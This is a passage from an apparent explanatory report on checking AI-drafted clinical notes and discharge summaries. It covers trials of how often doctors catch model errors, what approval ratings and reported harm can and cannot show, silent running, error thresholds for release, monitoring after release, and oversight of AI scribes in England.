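The weight λ is usually between 0 and 1, and is lower when the checker agrees poorly with the clinicians. Suppose clinicians find an error in 30% of the sampled notes, while the checker flags 40% of the sample and 45% of all the notes. The estimate is then 30% plus λ times the 5-point difference, which is between 30% and 35%. This method, called PPI++, needs new clinician readings for every model, but a poor checker can't make the estimate misleadingly precise, because λ falls towards zero and the estimate moves back to the clinicians' error rate. If clinicians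 read only 30 notes in full, their error rate and its wide interval should be the main result.

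## Whether clinicians catch the remaining errors, and when to release

Some errors get past every automated check, and hospitals usually rely on the clinician who reads and signs the note to remove them. But clinicians detect some kinds of error much better than others.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial posted on medRxiv in October 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive either a discharge document that staff assembled from standard templates or one drafted by an open-weight model running on site. Doctors edited the model's drafts before signing them. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had model-drafted documents.

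| Error in the drafts | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in the final record | Share corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% (61% to 93%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% (13% to 48%) |

The intervals are wide but don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A doctor who remembers the visit can recognise an addition as something that never happened. A wrong expansion is harder to notice because the notes contain the abbreviation and the expanded phrase is ordinary medical language. If the notes contain "PE normal" and the draft has pulmonary embolism ruled out, a doctor glancing between them will find "PE" in the expected place.

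No final record, with or without a machine draft, had a discrepancy that reviewers rated seriously consequential, but with only 58 machine-drafted records the true rate could still be 5%. Doctors left in 20 errors, about one for every three drafts. Families understood the two kinds of document about equally well. The trial took place in one department and did not follow the children's later health.

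A count of edits doesn't measure the errors a doctor failed to notice, as Yesil also points out. Doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts, so a manager who tracked only edits would have concluded that they were reviewing carefully.

### Blinded editors and planted errors

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, tested editing under time pressure at NYU Langone Health. For each of 100 admissions, they had two summaries of the hospital course, one written by a physician and one by a language model built into the record software. Ten residents had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether a physician or the model had written it. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions.

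The residents changed 31.5% of the machine text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. After editing, the senior physicians rated the machine versions 3 points more complete on a 10-point scale, but about 1 point worse for confabulations (invented content). Conciseness and cohesion did not clearly differ. Less editing is therefore not a sign of fewer errors. Because the ratings compare two edited texts, they don't show how many notes contained an invention, or whether the residents overlooked more inventions in the machine text or had more to find. The three-minute limit was also artificial, and a doctor who had treated the patient would know more than a resident after ten minutes with the record.

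*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) links the result to the tendency to trust polished AI output and overlook its mistakes. But the residents did not know which text came from the machine, so unless they recognised its style, trust in AI can't be the whole explanation. Fluent writing may by itself make readers less careful, whoever wrote it.

PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues that measured detection more directly. They asked 20 primary-care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, with errors planted in four of the replies. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, so only 25% to 35% corrected any given one.

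The drafts were replies to patients, not summaries, and the doctors may have been less careful because a missed error in a simulation harms nobody. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts had an error, and doctors who see errors much less often might be even less watchful.

Editing can also remove correct content. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency doctors in South Korea wrote notes for 50 past cases with and without drafts from a fine-tuned model. On a scale from 1 to 5, the edited drafts scored higher than the doctors' own notes for completeness (4.23 against 4.03) and correctness (4.38 against 4.20), according to JUCM. The unedited drafts scored higher still for completeness, at 4.34. The drop after editing is small, and the doctors may have cut some content deliberately, but it is a reason to check both the drafts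 and the signed notes for omissions.

### What approval and reported harm can show

The most encouraging report from live use is TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, which describes a ten-week pilot on an inpatient unit at Stanford. The pilot used MedAgentBrief, the note-by-note procedure that Grolleau and colleagues had tested, this time running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges. Eleven physicians received the drafts by email and were free to ignore them, and they used the text in 57% of discharges.

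The physicians rated 88 of 100 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided it posed no risk. The physicians reported omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Some omissions concerned diagnostic uncertainty. Because the physicians counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations, they may have noticed unsupported statements in up to 22% of the summaries.

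These physicians were well placed to judge the drafts because they were caring for the patients. But their feedback covers only the errors they noticed in the summaries they chose to comment on, which included 88 of the 219 they had used. A physician in a hurry may read less carefully and also skip the feedback form.

The pilot measured time savings as well as asking physicians about them, so the two can be compared. More than 65% of the physicians believed the tool saved them time, and nearly a third estimated the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. According to Stanford (2026), writing a whole discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. The pilot had no similar measurement to compare with the physicians' reports of harm.

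Many errors can go unreported when doctors rarely notice them. If doctors notice only 27% of wrong abbreviation expansions, as in the paediatric trial, and report none in 100 summaries, the true share of summaries with one could still be as high as 11%, compared with 3% if doctors noticed every one. The Stanford result is therefore reasonable evidence that obvious, dangerous errors were uncommon, but much weaker evidence about errors that look plausible.

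A tool that saves little time can still be useful. Average work exhaustion among the Stanford physicians fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although it rose for two of the ten who answered the survey. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that two scribes improved some measures of burnout but continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies.

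Checking a draft carefully may take up much of the time it saves. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial with simulated patients at Kyoto University Hospital, doctors who edited drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds faster than doctors who wrote their own. The 95% interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. A clinic that shortens appointments because it expects faster notes could leave its doctors too little time to check them.

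An Imperial College London study used a stronger design to measure approval. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed summaries of 1,294 real hospital stays without knowing which ones GPT-4o mini had written. They approved 92% of GPT-4o mini's summaries and 70% of the clinicians' summaries with at most minor changes.

The machine's summaries also did better on potential harm. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that 26.2% of them scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of clinicians' summaries. For plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. The reviewers compared the summaries with the full records, and because they were blinded, enthusiasm for AI can't easily explain these gaps.

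The same figures show that approval is a poor measure of safety. Since 92% of the machine summaries were approvable and 26.2% had a harm score of 3 or more, at least 18% must have been both. Some of these may have needed only a minor change to be safe, but patients would then depend on the doctor making that change. The assessment was also retrospective, and with a median stay of three days it provides little evidence about long, complicated admissions.

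The Imperial result is still a serious argument against requiring perfect drafts. Without a machine draft, patients get clinicians' ordinary summaries, and nearly half of those had a high harm score. A release rule should therefore compare the system with current practice and set separate limits for errors that doctors are likely to miss.

### Silent running on real cases

In silent running, the model summarises real consultations, but nobody treating the patients sees the output, and clinicians write their own notes as usual. The evaluator applies the validator, the statement check and the fact list to the model's notes, and clinicians read a sample in full. The clinic can test the system on its own consultations, with their background noise and unfinished sentences, without putting errors into patients' records. By contrast, the tool in the seven-hospital study was already in use when researchers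 measured its unsupported facts.

Silent running also allows a fair comparison because clinicians write their notes without seeing a draft. Reviewers can judge both notes by the same standard, provided they don't penalise clinicians for recording findings that nobody said aloud.

A test in which nobody edits the drafts can't show how well doctors correct them. A clinic can measure that separately by planting errors in some of a set of practice drafts kept outside the record system. If five doctors each review drafts containing four errors of the same kind, they have 20 chances in total to catch that kind of error. That is roughly enough to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 30%, but not from one of 60%. The planted errors should include wrongly expanded abbreviations and missing expressions of doubt as well as invented details.

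### Thresholds for each failure

The clinic should write down its thresholds, as well as its review standard, before it sees any results. The Imperial researchers decided in advance how much worse the machine's summaries could be than the clinicians' and still be acceptable.

A limit for drafts depends on how often doctors correct the error. If a share *d* of drafts contain a particular error and doctors correct a share *c* of those, then

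$$\text{share of signed notes with the error} = d\,(1-c)$$

Suppose the clinic will accept a given error in at most 1% of signed notes. The table shows how many drafts can contain that error without exceeding that limit, based on the detection rates from the paediatric trial and the low ends of their intervals.

| Error | Share doctors correct | Highest acceptable share of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 82% | 5.5% |
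| Unsupported addition, low end | 61% | 2.6% |
| Wrong expansion | 27% | 1.4% |
| Wrong expansion, low end | 13% | 1.2% |

If clinicians read 60 notes and find no unsupported additions, the true rate could still be 4.9%, which is just inside the limit of 5.5%. To show that wrongly expanded abbreviations affect fewer than 1.4% of drafts, they would have to read more than 200 notes without finding one, which would take about 70 hours. A small clinic can't spare that much time, so it is better to prevent the error. The prompt can instruct the model to keep abbreviations as they are in the source, and a program can expand the unambiguous ones from a department-approved list. A person should expand the ambiguous ones in any letter meant for a patient.

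For the telephone clinic, a complete set of release rules might look like this:

| Failure | Needed for release | When a check finds it in a live draft |
|---|---|---|
| Broken length or format rule | At least 95% of new notes pass after two repairs | The doctor writes the note without a draft |
| Invented examination, allergy, drug or dose | None in 60 notes read in full | The software blanks the section and displays the reason |
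| Other unsupported statement | Not clearly more common than in clinicians' notes | The doctor sees the statement beside the nearest source passage |
| Missing critical fact | Not clearly more common than in clinicians' notes | The doctor sees the missing fact and its source passage |
| Wrong expansion | A program blocks expansions that are not on the approved list | The software restores the abbreviation |

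The numbers are examples, and each clinic has to decide what it can accept. "Not clearly more common" is a weak condition in a small sample, so the clinic should also write down the largest difference it would tolerate.

Withholding a whole note for every flag would be impractical, because a checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct statements would flag most error-free notes of 30 statements. Blanking only the sections where errors are most dangerous would withhold less. If a correct note has four statements about examinations, allergies or drugs, the same checker would blank at least one of those sections in about 19% of cases, and the doctor would have to fill in a line or two. The blank must not read "Not documented", because the doctor could mistake a failed check for a statement about the consultation.

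### Source passages beside the statements

According to Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone changed the tool after its pilot so that every fact in a summary links to the original clinical note. The links save doctors a search through the record and could help them catch the errors they miss most. A doctor who sees "PE normal" in the note beside "no pulmonary embolism" in the summary is more likely to notice that the abbreviation was expanded wrongly.

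It is not yet clear how much links help. The hospital planned a randomised trial of the tool's effect on note quality and charting time, but the pilot tested summaries from before this change. A link can falsely reassure a hurried doctor if it leads to a passage that only resembles the statement. When no passage supports a statement, the software should leave the space beside it visibly empty instead of showing the nearest match without comment.

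Links can't show an omission, so the screen also needs a separate list of critical facts that the fact check could not find in the draft. In the telephone case, that list would include the advice to call back.

### Comparing drafts with signed notes

After release, the clinic should keep each unedited draft with its source transcript and the signed note. Reviewers can sort the errors in a sample of drafts into those the doctor corrected and those left in the signed note, and calculate a detection rate for each kind of error. They should also check whether the doctor removed any correct facts. They should separately assess anything the doctor added, because it may be true even if the transcript does not contain it.

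Feedback forms and edit counts are easier to collect, but they cannot reveal errors that the physician overlooked. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot that used both measures. In it, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them (4.7%), and the vendor supplied the percentage of text that physicians had edited.

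Comparing every note by hand takes too long. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* reports that a structured review at Salford Royal Hospital in England takes 8 minutes 35 seconds per discharge summary. At that rate, the 1,876 summaries that clinicians assessed would have taken about 268 hours, and a further 107,000 from the same period would take more than 15,000 hours. The Salford researchers turned to language models for this reason. A clinic that does the same still needs people to review a sample of the notes to measure what the automatic reviewer misses.

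A small random sample can reveal a serious problem. Suppose the agreed limit for a particular error is 1% of signed notes. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding three or more notes with the error in a sample of 50 would be about 1.4%. Finding three would therefore be good grounds for suspending the drafts while someone investigates. One confirmed case of an invented allergy or a wrong dose should be enough to trigger an investigation.

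The clinic also needs a new test whenever it changes the model, its quantisation, the prompt, the note template or the speech recogniser. It can keep a fixed set of consultations, run the old and new versions on all of them, and have clinicians read the notes whose check results changed, along with some whose results didn't. It should add recent consultations now and then, because staff who keep adjusting the prompt against the same set will eventually tune it to those consultations. A larger change needs another period of silent running. Local models have the advantage of staying the same until the clinic replaces them, whereas an outside supplier may update a hosted model on its own schedule. A contract with such a supplier should require notice of every change, and the clinic should record which version produced each stored draft.

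### What regulators require

England leaves much of this to the hospital or practice that uses the tool. In August 2026, Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, and that patients were often the ones who noticed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 different scribes were in use across the health service.

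One patient read in a note that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, when the test result had read "null demyelination". A rule that searches for "no", "denies" and "without" would miss that error unless it also searched for "null". Another note included an instruction for a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. A third summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

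The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, has not classified AI scribes as devices, so they don't have to pass its tests of safety and effectiveness before a clinic uses them. Stanciuc writes that there is no England-wide oversight of the tools. NHS England's requirement to obtain a supplier's error rate does little to fill this gap without a standard for measuring that rate. Definitions of a medical device differ between countries, so a clinic outside Britain has to ask its own regulator whether a summariser counts as one.

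Healthwatch also warned that inaccuracies may stay in a record if the patient doesn't catch them. Patients can't be expected to check a dose or a diagnosis, but they know some things that a later reader of the note does not. If the woman in the telephone case received a copy of her summary, she could point out that nobody had examined her. Giving patients the summary and a simple way to report mistakes is an easy addition to monitoring, as long as the clinic doesn't count their silence as evidence that the note is correct.
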